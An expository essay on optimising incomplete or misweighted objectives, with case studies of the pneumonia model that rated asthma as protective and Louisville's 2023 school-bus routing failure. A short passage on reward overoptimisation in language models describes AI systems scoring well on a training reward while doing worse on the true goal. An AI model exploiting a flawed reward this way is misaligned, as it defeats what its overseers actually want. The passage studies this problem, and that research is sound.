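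The condition also excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. Neth argues that an incomplete objective can obviously do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the square-root example, value cannot go below zero, and scoring x alone still produced the worst full split.

Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, fully optimising the incomplete objective leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the allocation example, the condition holds for someone who starts with 5 and 5. It fails for someone who starts with 1 and 1, with eight hours idle, because that starting point is worth 2, less than the lopsided answer's 3.16.

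This seems a better test than compactness for someone judging a proposal. They only have to decide whether losing the unmentioned thing entirely would be worse than the present situation, which doesn't require a formula for the true value. But they must still be able to name the thing.

Neth also compares the loss with what it would take to avoid it. In the allocation example, a complete objective is worth 1.31 more than scoring x alone. If finding out about y would use up more than that, leaving y out is the right decision.

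Experiments have found similar curves outside toy models. Neth cites 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to optimise a simplified model of what they wanted and saw the same rise and fall. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies the argument to language models by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. Behaviour that is optimal for the training reward can then score worse than other behaviour on the true reward, even though the model is doing what it was trained to do.

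More accurate scoring does not solve this, because even a perfect measurement of the specified factors does not measure the omitted one. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (a type of generative model), distinguishes a reward model that predicts its target badly from one whose target leaves out part of what users need.

### Including every factor with the wrong weights

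Listing every factor does not guarantee a good result either. Suppose the true value is √x + √y, and the designer remembers y but writes the objective as 3x + y. The system puts all ten units into x, just as it would if the designer had forgotten y.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, generalise this to objectives that increase with every attribute the human cares about but may trade them off at different rates from the human. They prove that for any possible state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind leads to that state, however little the human values it. In their example, a restaurant system's objective rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction, but trades them off so that the system serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

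Another of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. The objective scores three of them correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a system that maximises the objective chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings. A single wrong score could still determine which setting the system chooses, and a check of randomly chosen settings would almost certainly miss it.

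These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They describe one of their constructions as not particularly natural. This limit matters because a designer who remembers to include satisfaction will usually give it a sensible weight.

They suggest searching less hard for the highest score. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options. In the allocation example, a system that scores x alone and picks from the top fifth of splits chooses x between 8 and 10. The true value then averages 3.94, compared with 3.16 when the system maximises x. The designer gets this improvement without knowing that y exists, but the method does worse than maximising in cases like 3x + y, where the objective was fine.

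### Leaving the rest unchanged, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies of their own. One requires the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so any gain in the score is a real gain. If x and y both start at 2 and there are six idle hours, the robot keeps y at 2 and raises x to 8, the same answer the crude floor gave.

The difficulty is making a robot preserve attributes that nobody has listed. The logic-based planner could assume that whatever its axioms did not mention stayed the same, but the robot must keep it the same, so it needs some way to detect changes in the unlisted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes.

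Their other remedy is for the human to check the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This can't help against a robot that might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, so they assume that whatever the robot takes from y goes into x. The human then scores the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value gained per unit of the shared resource. When x has 2 units and y has 8, an extra unit of x is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of y, so the human scores x. When each has 5, their sensitivities are equal and the human switches the robot off.

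The human can stop the robot at the best split if it moves one unit between reviews, but if it moves eight, it reaches 10 and 0 before the next review.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each review the human scores only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Neth objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and the true value, and someone who could do that would have little need for an incomplete objective.

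Neth's alternative is to optimise the best objective available, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better objective. Dantzig did something similar each morning with the next menu. Of the remedies, this one requires the least knowledge, only a sense of whether things are improving, though in practice it can also draw on what workers do when they depart from a plan. It is not guaranteed to find the best state, and the damage may appear late or have another cause, such as a natural disaster.

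### The objective as evidence

Dantzig measured fullness with ordinary meals in mind. His formula worked reasonably well for choosing between those, but not for judging a diet of 200 bouillon cubes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) likewise proposes that a robot should treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer considered.

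"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who writes an objective for a robot that must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that optimises the objective as written may later drive straight into lava.

The method assumes that Alice chose an objective that works well in her test situations. In symbols,

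P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that the robot would be expected to earn in those situations by following the stated objective. The number β expresses how good Alice is at writing objectives, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work backwards from the stated objective to the possible true ones.

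Suppose crossing a patch of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice, and the robot starts with these values equally likely. On a map without lava, the robot should do the same thing whichever value is correct, so V is the same for all three. The values therefore remain equally likely after the robot has read the objective, and it has in effect worked out that Alice's instructions contain no information about lava.

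The robot must also act on its uncertainty about the objective. If driving through the lava saves time worth 4 points, the average result across the plausible objectives is a gain of 4, and a robot that maximises the average drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible objectives. The worst result of driving through the lava is −6, so the robot goes round.

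The tests used simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5% of the area. In the harder versions the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot encountered lava substantially less often with the new method than with literal optimisation. Both approaches did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. Under literal optimisation, the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The new method had to infer the true objective from routes planned on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

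The main weakness is that planning for the worst makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would go around an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important next step.

The method also needs some sign that the situation is new. If lava and dirt produced the same sensor readings, the robot would have no reason for caution. The method therefore can't help with missing conditions that the sensors don't register, such as a rule, a promise or an allergy.

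*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the method to several objectives. The designer writes each one for a single environment, and the robot combines them as separate evidence about the true objective. The designer no longer has to find one formula that works everywhere, but the objectives still leave out any situation the designer never considered.

### Penalties for side effects

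A different approach is to subtract points for changing the world more than the task requires. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the version called *attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. The robot asks how well it could still achieve each of them after an action, compared with doing nothing:

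adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the ordinary reward for action *a*, and Qᵢ(a) is the best total reward available for auxiliary goal *i* after that action. λ sets how heavily changes count. The idea is that an action that alters the prospects of many unrelated goals probably also affects something the designer cares about but did not mention.

Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 points, on which it knocks over a shelf, or a long route worth 8 that disturbs nothing. Two auxiliary goals are each worth 5 if the robot does nothing. Knocking over the shelf lowers one to 1 and raises the other to 6, because the way to it is now clearer. The changes, 4 and 1, add up to 5, and dividing by 10 gives 0.5. With λ at 2, the short route scores 9 and the robot still takes it. With λ at 5, the short route scores 7.5 and the robot takes the long one.

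The designer has to choose λ, and the original method gives no principled way to do so. If λ is too low, the shelf falls, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing. Overman and Bayati list two further limitations: the robot must calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, and the method gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their own method replaces those calculations with any available scores and adjusts λ during use, according to the harm observed. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of harm, but only for harm that someone has arranged to measure.

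The comparison also needs a suitable baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that the starting state is a poor choice because the robot would lose points for changes it did not cause. If someone else moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to put it back. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this and ensures that inaction carries no penalty. The robot must then predict what would happen if it did nothing, so a condition missing from its model can distort the penalty too.

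For someone worried about missing conditions, the penalty's main weakness is the choice of auxiliary goals. The designer doesn't have to name the missing condition, but at least one of the goals has to depend on it. If salt affects none of the goals, a diet program with this penalty can still recommend 200 bouillon cubes.

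## The hospital model that rated asthma as protective

A condition can affect every record in a data set without appearing in any column. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained computer models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was true of the patients in the records, but acting on it could have killed people, because the records left out how hospitals had treated those patients.

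### Choosing patients to treat at home

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to find as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia had led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and people with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables for each patient, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and asthma, but none that recorded the treatment.

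The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it predicted would survive had died. When this group included about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of them had died, for every model. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The team would have needed more than 27,000 patients to distinguish logistic regression, a standard statistical method, from any of the other seven.

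*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned if-then rules from the same records. When labelling a patient who died as low-risk counted the same as labelling a survivor as high-risk, the program's rules labelled 4,305 test patients low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers then gave the first error 30 times the weight of the second. The new rules labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, which met the clinicians' target death rate of about 1%.

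But these deaths were all among patients in hospital. Both papers state that using the models to send people home requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. So the researchers knew their data had a gap, but they could not tell from this general warning which patients it would affect.

### The doctors' explanation

Rich Caruana had trained the project's neural network, whose hundreds of internal weights are very hard for a person to interpret. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he recalls that the rule learner produced the asthma rule one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. They explained that hospitals probably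 admitted most of these patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. They added that people with asthma also probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) gives the intensive care explanation without qualification. The explanation is very plausible, but it could not be checked with the 46 variables. Which explanation is right matters for a patient sent home, who would lose the benefit of intensive care but might keep some of the benefit of having come in early.

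### A correct prediction and a wrong decision

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Of the patients with asthma, 5% die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. Of the other 900 patients, 11% die.

| Policy | Deaths among 100 asthma patients | Deaths among 900 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for asthma patients | 5 | 99 | 104 |
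| Asthma patients sent home | 20 | 99 | 119 |

A model trained under the first policy correctly learns that asthma patients have a 5% risk, and a test on new patients from the same hospitals would confirm it. Suppose the hospitals then start sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The asthma patients go home without intensive care, their death rate returns to 20%, and 15 more people die.

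The model estimated an asthma patient's risk of death under the existing treatment policy, but a doctor deciding where to treat the patient needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. In the formula for a recommendation at the start, M(a, D) predicts what follows from choosing option a. The pneumonia models did not include a, so they calculated the same risk from the facts about the patient whether the doctor was considering a hospital bed or sending the patient home with a prescription.

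The existing treatment policy can determine whether asthma appears harmful or protective, even when the disease itself is unchanged. If hospitals give intensive care to a randomly chosen share q of asthma patients, the patients' recorded death rate is 20% − 15% × q. When q is 1, the rate is 5%. When q is 0.6, it is 11%, the same as for everyone else. Below 0.6, the model rates asthma as dangerous.

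Whether 5% is the right number therefore depends on its use. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside. The insurer is not changing anyone's treatment, so it should use the model as it stands.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this kind of estimate a risk "under current care" and find the same problem in models that doctors use today. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and British doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored the fact that some people in their data began taking statins during those years. A patient may therefore get a low score partly because similar patients later took the drug, and the score doesn't show what would happen without it.

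### Why more records would not help

The estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 asthma patients and 0.2 with 10,000. More such records will bring the estimate closer to 5% but won't move it towards 20%, because they include no asthma patients who went without intensive care. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network's error rate stopped improving noticeably after about 3,000 training cases. They had more than enough records to predict deaths in hospital, but no records of patients treated at home.

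Adding a column for treatment, the obvious repair, can make things worse. van Geloven and colleagues describe a model based on over 400,000 people in New Zealand that includes whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes and takes the medication, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The difference probably comes from a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, rather than from the pills. Doctors prescribe the pills to people with that history, which raises the risk by itself. The pneumonia data could have had a similar flaw. If doctors had withheld intensive care only from the mildest asthma cases, and 2% of those patients had died, a model with a treatment column would have predicted that intensive care more than doubles the risk.

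Training only on treated patients doesn't avoid the problem either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated primary aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome separately for each treatment under consideration. The cleanest evidence for this comes from trials that assign treatment at random. Cooper and colleagues had rejected such a trial for pneumonia as unethical, because it would have sent some severely ill people home. Without random assignment, researchers must measure everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and adjust for it. This brings back the original difficulty, since a factor that nobody thought to record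 will distort the comparison. van Geloven and colleagues are right that computing power cannot remove it.

### Reading the model

The asthma problem was easy to fix. According to Caruana and colleagues, the logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and someone could correct this by changing the sign of one weight or setting it to zero. The neural network could be repaired too, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. The team still decided not to use the network on real patients, because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home.

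The caution sacrificed little performance on this data set, where the methods did almost equally well. It would have sacrificed more on another pneumonia data set, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a readable model that was also accurate. It adds up risk scores for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease, and he suspects that these patients, too, got care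 earlier and more aggressively. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not notice those patterns in the 1990s, though another model might have learned them from the same records.

Finding a bad pattern also doesn't reveal the correct score. Models of this kind add up *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. In the invented example, patients without asthma have log odds of −2.09, which corresponds to an 11% risk. The model learns an asthma score of −0.85, which lowers the risk to 5%. An expert who sets that score to zero raises the predicted risk to 11%, but the true risk at home is 20%, which needs a score of +0.70. No calculation on the inpatient records can produce that score. Deleting the asthma column, which Caruana also rejects as a solution, has the further drawback that the model may learn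 part of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 variables.

The main limit of reading a model is that the reader must already know enough to suspect an error. As Caruana says, nobody needs medical training to question a rule that asthma protects against dying of pneumonia. But a less familiar disease might have a death rate of 30% at home and 13% in hospital, where other patients die at a rate of 11%. The model would learn that this disease raises the risk slightly. A doctor reading through dozens of graphs would probably accept that as reasonable, although the error is larger than the one for asthma. The method also relies on the doctor's corrections being improvements, and whether human reviewers improve on a score has to be tested.

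### Accurate models that do harm

The team never used the neural network on patients, so its asthma problem harmed nobody. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical proofs and simulations, with no patient data, to study whether the usual checks would expose such harm if a hospital did use a model. In its setup, a hospital that has been giving a treatment to everyone or to no one introduces a model that divides patients into two groups, and then treats only one group. The paper compares the model's AUC before and after the change.

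Their leading example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with terminal cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 fewer people survive six months. Yet the model's AUC, measured on survival, rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because more of the patients it expected to die early now do.

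In the invented asthma example, the AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.46 once asthma patients are sent home, because patients the model rated as safe start dying. Monitoring would eventually detect the drop, but only after the extra deaths and only if someone counted deaths at home. The project's database covered hospital inpatients, so asthma patients who died at home would not have appeared in it.

A falling AUC isn't a reliable sign that a model is failing either. If a model correctly identifies high-risk patients and treatment then saves many of them, its predictions will look worse because those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match observed rates, so about 5% of the patients given a 5% risk of death die. In their setup, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either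 it has changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments, even though its calibration would look excellent.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which all patients are treated alike before the model is deployed. Real hospitals rarely do this, and the hospitals in the pneumonia data evidently did not. But the simulations also produced harmful models whose AUC stayed stable or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. This shows that good predictions after deployment are not evidence of safety. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such software still focuses mainly on predictive performance. They recommend giving the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those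 of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues suggested much the same trial in 1997.

A harmful policy can also prevent a hospital from collecting evidence of the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. People who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, so they stop receiving ECMO and more of them die. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a poor prediction. In a hospital that otherwise follows its model, those cases may be the only records that could show the model was wrong.

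## The Louisville school bus routes

A bad bus plan is obvious within a day, unlike a harmful hospital policy, which may leave no trace in the hospital's records. On 9 August 2023, the first day of school in Louisville, Kentucky, bus drivers for Jefferson County Public Schools were following new routes that a company called AlphaRoute had computed so that the district could manage with fewer buses. About two-thirds of the morning bus arrivals that GPS recorded came after the bell, and WDRB reported that some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools for more than a week.

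The school board hired a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* (March 2024), draws on 101 interviews, a survey of school principals, the buses' GPS data and the spreadsheet in which AlphaRoute and the district set the plan's conditions. Some of the missing conditions can be traced to a single cell in that spreadsheet.

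### Too few drivers

The district would have had a difficult start to the year with any set of routes. It had ended the previous year with 731 routes, and staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August. It was also introducing a school choice plan that let students in West Louisville choose a school near home instead of a distant one. Students already at a school could stay there, so the buses had to serve the old and new plans at once. Staff thought this would take about 100 extra routes, and AlphaRoute's modelling put the number at 125. Prismatic found no sign that anyone gave the school board either estimate.

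The district responded by staggering the start times. If schools open at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, one bus can serve three of them in a morning, whereas most drivers had previously made two runs. AlphaRoute computed the start times and then the routes, and in July 2023 it told the district it had a solution with 567 buses.

### "60?"

AlphaRoute had asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives, constraints and policies. For the main objective, staff wrote that they wanted more efficiency to improve the student experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note beside this was to reduce the number of buses and move certain types of school to particular start times. Crowding and ride length remained only as upper limits, so making rides shorter than the maximum did not improve a plan's score.

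Staff also answered questions about timing, and AlphaRoute later entered its own values in the same spreadsheet.

| AlphaRoute's question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's value |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop, however many students are there | "60?" | 30 |
| Further seconds per student getting on or off | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes before the opening bell that buses must arrive | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |

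Prismatic takes the question marks to mean that the person answering did not know what figures the district was using. Routing software needs a number, and the one somebody entered carried no sign of that doubt. Prismatic gives no reason for halving the first two figures. All four changes made it easier to find a plan with few buses and harder to drive the routes on time. But AlphaRoute also lowered the maximum load from 66 students to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools, which tends to require more buses.

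These figures could have been measured rather than guessed. A few people with stopwatches could have timed the stops in a morning and found out whether 60 was any better than 30.

The same spreadsheet included questions about how early buses could drop students off and how late they could collect them. One answer was 40 minutes. Some staff told Prismatic they thought AlphaRoute understood this was only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute described it as generally acceptable in its progress reports. A person would take "up to 40 minutes if you must" to mean that 10 would be better, but an optimiser with no penalty for waiting scores 10 and 40 equally and will use the full 40 wherever that saves a bus.

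### What the spreadsheet left out

AlphaRoute's list of questions did not cover whether students with disabilities needed more time to board, although loading a wheelchair takes far longer than letting a student walk on. It also left out whether to use smaller vehicles for a few students in a remote area, and how far apart stops should be. Prismatic acknowledges that the two sides may have discussed some of these matters elsewhere. Even so, in a number of cases the resulting plan did not account for the equipment that students' special education programmes legally required.

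The five-minute arrival rule also left students who depend on school meals too little time to collect and eat breakfast in the cafeteria before the bell. The food services department would presumably have noticed this at once, but it had no meaningful role in the planning. Asking the department would have taken little effort, but someone would first have had to realise that the bus schedule affected breakfast.

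One of the omitted facts, how many students actually rode the bus, would have made the problem easier. The district planned seats for all of the roughly 63,000 students eligible to ride, but state figures for the previous year showed only about 50,000 riding on an average day. Districts that count their riders can assign more students to a bus than it has seats. Prismatic mentions one that may assign up to 150 high school students to a single run because only a fraction turn up. Louisville's leaders relied on what one of them called a "gut feeling". AlphaRoute requested ridership data in June 2023, after the board had fixed the start times, but apparently received a list of eligible students instead.

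This kind of omission is hard to notice because nobody complains about empty seats. It also shows that adding conditions does not always make a plan more expensive. The planners might have been able to use more realistic stop times without adding buses if they had known how many children would be at the stops.

### What the transport department knew

People in the district who had no part in planning knew about other conditions. The transport staff had more than 100 years of combined experience running school buses, but the leadership kept them out of most of the work. The transport director asked to join the planning team and was refused. Staff gave Prismatic various reasons for this: the director was fairly new, the department had other problems, and its specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

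When the department's coordinators saw the routes in mid-July, they quickly found problems. Some neighbouring schools should have had the same start time so that they could share buses, while others needed different times because their buses would block the same roads. Some directions required drivers to turn round in the middle of a street or take roads that a bus would have to back out of. Other routes required children to cross a multilane road without a crosswalk to reach their stop. Knowledge of this kind is largely tacit, so a coordinator who would never have thought to write "do not send a bus down this road" could still recognise the mistake on a map. Researchers can recover some of what drivers know from recordings of the routes they take, but such recordings would not have covered journeys that nobody had yet driven.

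Drivers also lost routines that had made their work easier under the old plan. A driver's afternoon run had generally been the morning run in reverse, but Prismatic estimates that this was not true of as many as 90% of the new runs. A coordinator who added a child missing from a morning run had no easy way to find out which of the district's other bus compounds handled the matching afternoon run. Drivers used to about 12 pages of directions received more than 30, some of them for unfamiliar parts of the county.

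Total mileage was not part of the objective, and it rose. AlphaRoute had meant the unreversed runs to reduce both mileage and the number of buses, but the district's buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, with the same number of school days. Prismatic suspects that the main reasons were these runs and a sharp reduction in the use of depots, where children had changed to the bus for their school. Students keeping their old schools may also have contributed.

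By August, the district's leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Of the 101 principals who had concerns about their routes, 94 told someone. One school's team pointed out that some of its buses were not due until more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office in effect replied that they should see what happened on the first day. In these cases the condition was already in the plan's timetable, so a better form or a more careful optimiser would not have helped. Someone with the authority to delay the plan needed to act on what staff were reporting.

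### Thirty seconds at fifteen stops

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bus makes 15 stops on the way to each school and that each stop takes 60 seconds, as the staff guessed. If the plan allows only 30 seconds per stop, the bus finishes the run 7.5 minutes late. It was due five minutes before the bell, so it arrives 2.5 minutes after it.

The driver then starts the second run 7.5 minutes late and loses another 7.5 minutes on the way. If the plan has no other spare time, the morning goes like this:

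| Opening bell | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes after the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:42:30 | 2.5 |
| 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:50 | 10 |
| 9:40 | 9:35 | 9:57:30 | 17.5 |

With a 15-minute margin, the lower end of the staff's answer, the same bus would have reached the first two schools in time and the third 7.5 minutes late. The margin would have absorbed much of the error in the stop times, even though nobody chose it with that error in mind.

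The GPS data from 9 August show a similar pattern. Of the recorded arrivals, 45% were late at schools with a 7:40 start, 74% at those with an 8:40 start and 82% at those with a 9:40 start. Some of these readings may be false, because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries properly and some depots were close to schools. No one can tell how much of the delay came from the stop times, since drivers were also dealing with new areas and thousands of added stops. But the pattern is what one would expect when each bus carries its delay into the next run.

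The missing seconds also helped make the plan look efficient. Suppose the buses must make 6,000 stops before each bell, each stop adds 2.5 minutes of driving, and a run can last at most 45 minutes. If a stop takes 30 seconds, a bus can make 15 of them and the district needs 400 buses. If it takes 60 seconds, a bus can make only 12 and the district needs 500. A plan that assumes 30 seconds therefore appears to save 100 buses, but if stops actually take 60 seconds, each of its 45-minute runs takes 52.5 minutes.

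A plan that minimises buses tends to have no *slack*, meaning time or capacity beyond what the calculation requires. If one bus has ten spare minutes, the optimiser can assign it stops from another bus and perhaps eliminate the other bus. Like the unscored attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, spare minutes tend to shrink to the minimum allowed, which in Louisville was five minutes before the bell. A human planner working from last year's routes usually leaves some slack by accident, because combining runs perfectly is too much work.

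Mistakes in the data also don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a planner's travel-time estimates are too low for half the roads and too high for the other half, but correct on average. An optimiser will favour the roads with underestimated times, so the plan it picks will run late on average.

Slack can compensate for a condition that nobody listed, provided the condition only causes delay. For example, 15 spare minutes help with a slow wheelchair lift, a road closure or a parent who wants to talk to the driver. They don't help a child who has no stop, or who must cross a multilane road to reach one. Slack also requires more buses and drivers. With about 550 drivers available, realistic stop times and a proper margin might have shown that no acceptable plan existed. That would have been useful to know in February 2023, when the board could still have delayed the choice plan or decided which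 service to reduce.

### The missing stops and the disputed audit

In the days after the failure, AlphaRoute pointed out that district staff had added stops to its plan, raising the total from 33,363 to 38,389, and that some routes' travel times did not account for the added stops. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, also blamed the additions at first. "I'm not going to put it on the company," he said, according to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office*.

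Prismatic replied that the original plan had left out stops that children needed. It estimates that staff had to add:

- 3,000 for about 1,500 students who were keeping their old schools;
- 1,250 for students who had a stop only in the morning or only in the afternoon;
- 200 for two schools that the plan had mostly omitted;
- 298 for daycare centres and after-school programmes;
- 270 for stops on the wrong side of the road and for overloaded buses.

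These add up to 5,018, close to the number in dispute, but they are estimates. Neither the company nor the district could tell Prismatic how many stops staff had added for each reason.

AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the finding about two omitted schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He also disputed the timing, saying that the company had delivered what it meant to be the final routes in May, and that the district then asked for a new solution and took until mid-June to supply the data. Emails obtained by the station show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. Hanlon also said Prismatic had a conflict of interest because it too advises districts on routes and start times.

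AlphaRoute repeated these objections in a 16-page response to the board. In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, answered that the May files were incomplete and that the district had received them to check stop locations, not to judge the routes. She had also told the station that her firm does not sell algorithms or routing software.

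The conflict of interest calls for some caution about the estimated stop counts and about who caused the delay, since a firm that helps districts with their routes could benefit from a rival's failure. It matters less for the spreadsheet, which shows the district's answers beside AlphaRoute's values, and none of the objections that Louisville Public Media reported concern those figures. AlphaRoute's own explanation also depends on the plan's lack of slack, because if adding stops made the buses late, the plan had no room for those stops, whether they corrected the company's omissions or the district's.

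Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* reports that district managers agreed with all but one of the audit's recommendations but objected to what Prieto had told the board at a public meeting. For example, she had said that the district was only 17 drivers short, which its operations chief, Rob Fulk, called "patently false". Managers also rejected her comparison with Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which serves a similar number of eligible students with 519 buses. Prismatic had described that district as much larger in area, but managers replied that much of that area is water in the Chesapeake Bay.

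The district hired its own routing team and began installing integrated GPS, cameras and routing software. It also reduced the number of students the routes had to serve. WDRB reported a proposal to end busing for 14,000 students, mostly at magnet schools (schools with special programmes that draw students from across the district) and traditional schools. The board approved cuts to magnet busing in April 2024, although Prismatic had warned that denying those students transport would be inequitable. The cuts left more slack in the remaining routes, but some families lost the bus they had relied on to attend the school they chose.

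### Boston's start times

AlphaRoute has said it did not use AI, and it told the school board that its start times came from algorithms and mathematical modelling. An outside commentator in Fortune (2023), who had not evaluated the technology, thought people had "trusted that AI would be a magic fix". Whether the program is called AI makes little difference to what went wrong, because any program that searches for the fewest buses will plan for 30 seconds per stop if someone enters that figure.

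The company grew out of a partnership between researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's public schools, which had already led to a different kind of failure. In 2017 Boston announced new school start times that the researchers' algorithm had computed. The schedule met the goals the district had set, including later starts for older students. But many parents objected that the new hours clashed with their work and childcare, and the district withdrew the plan before any school had used it.

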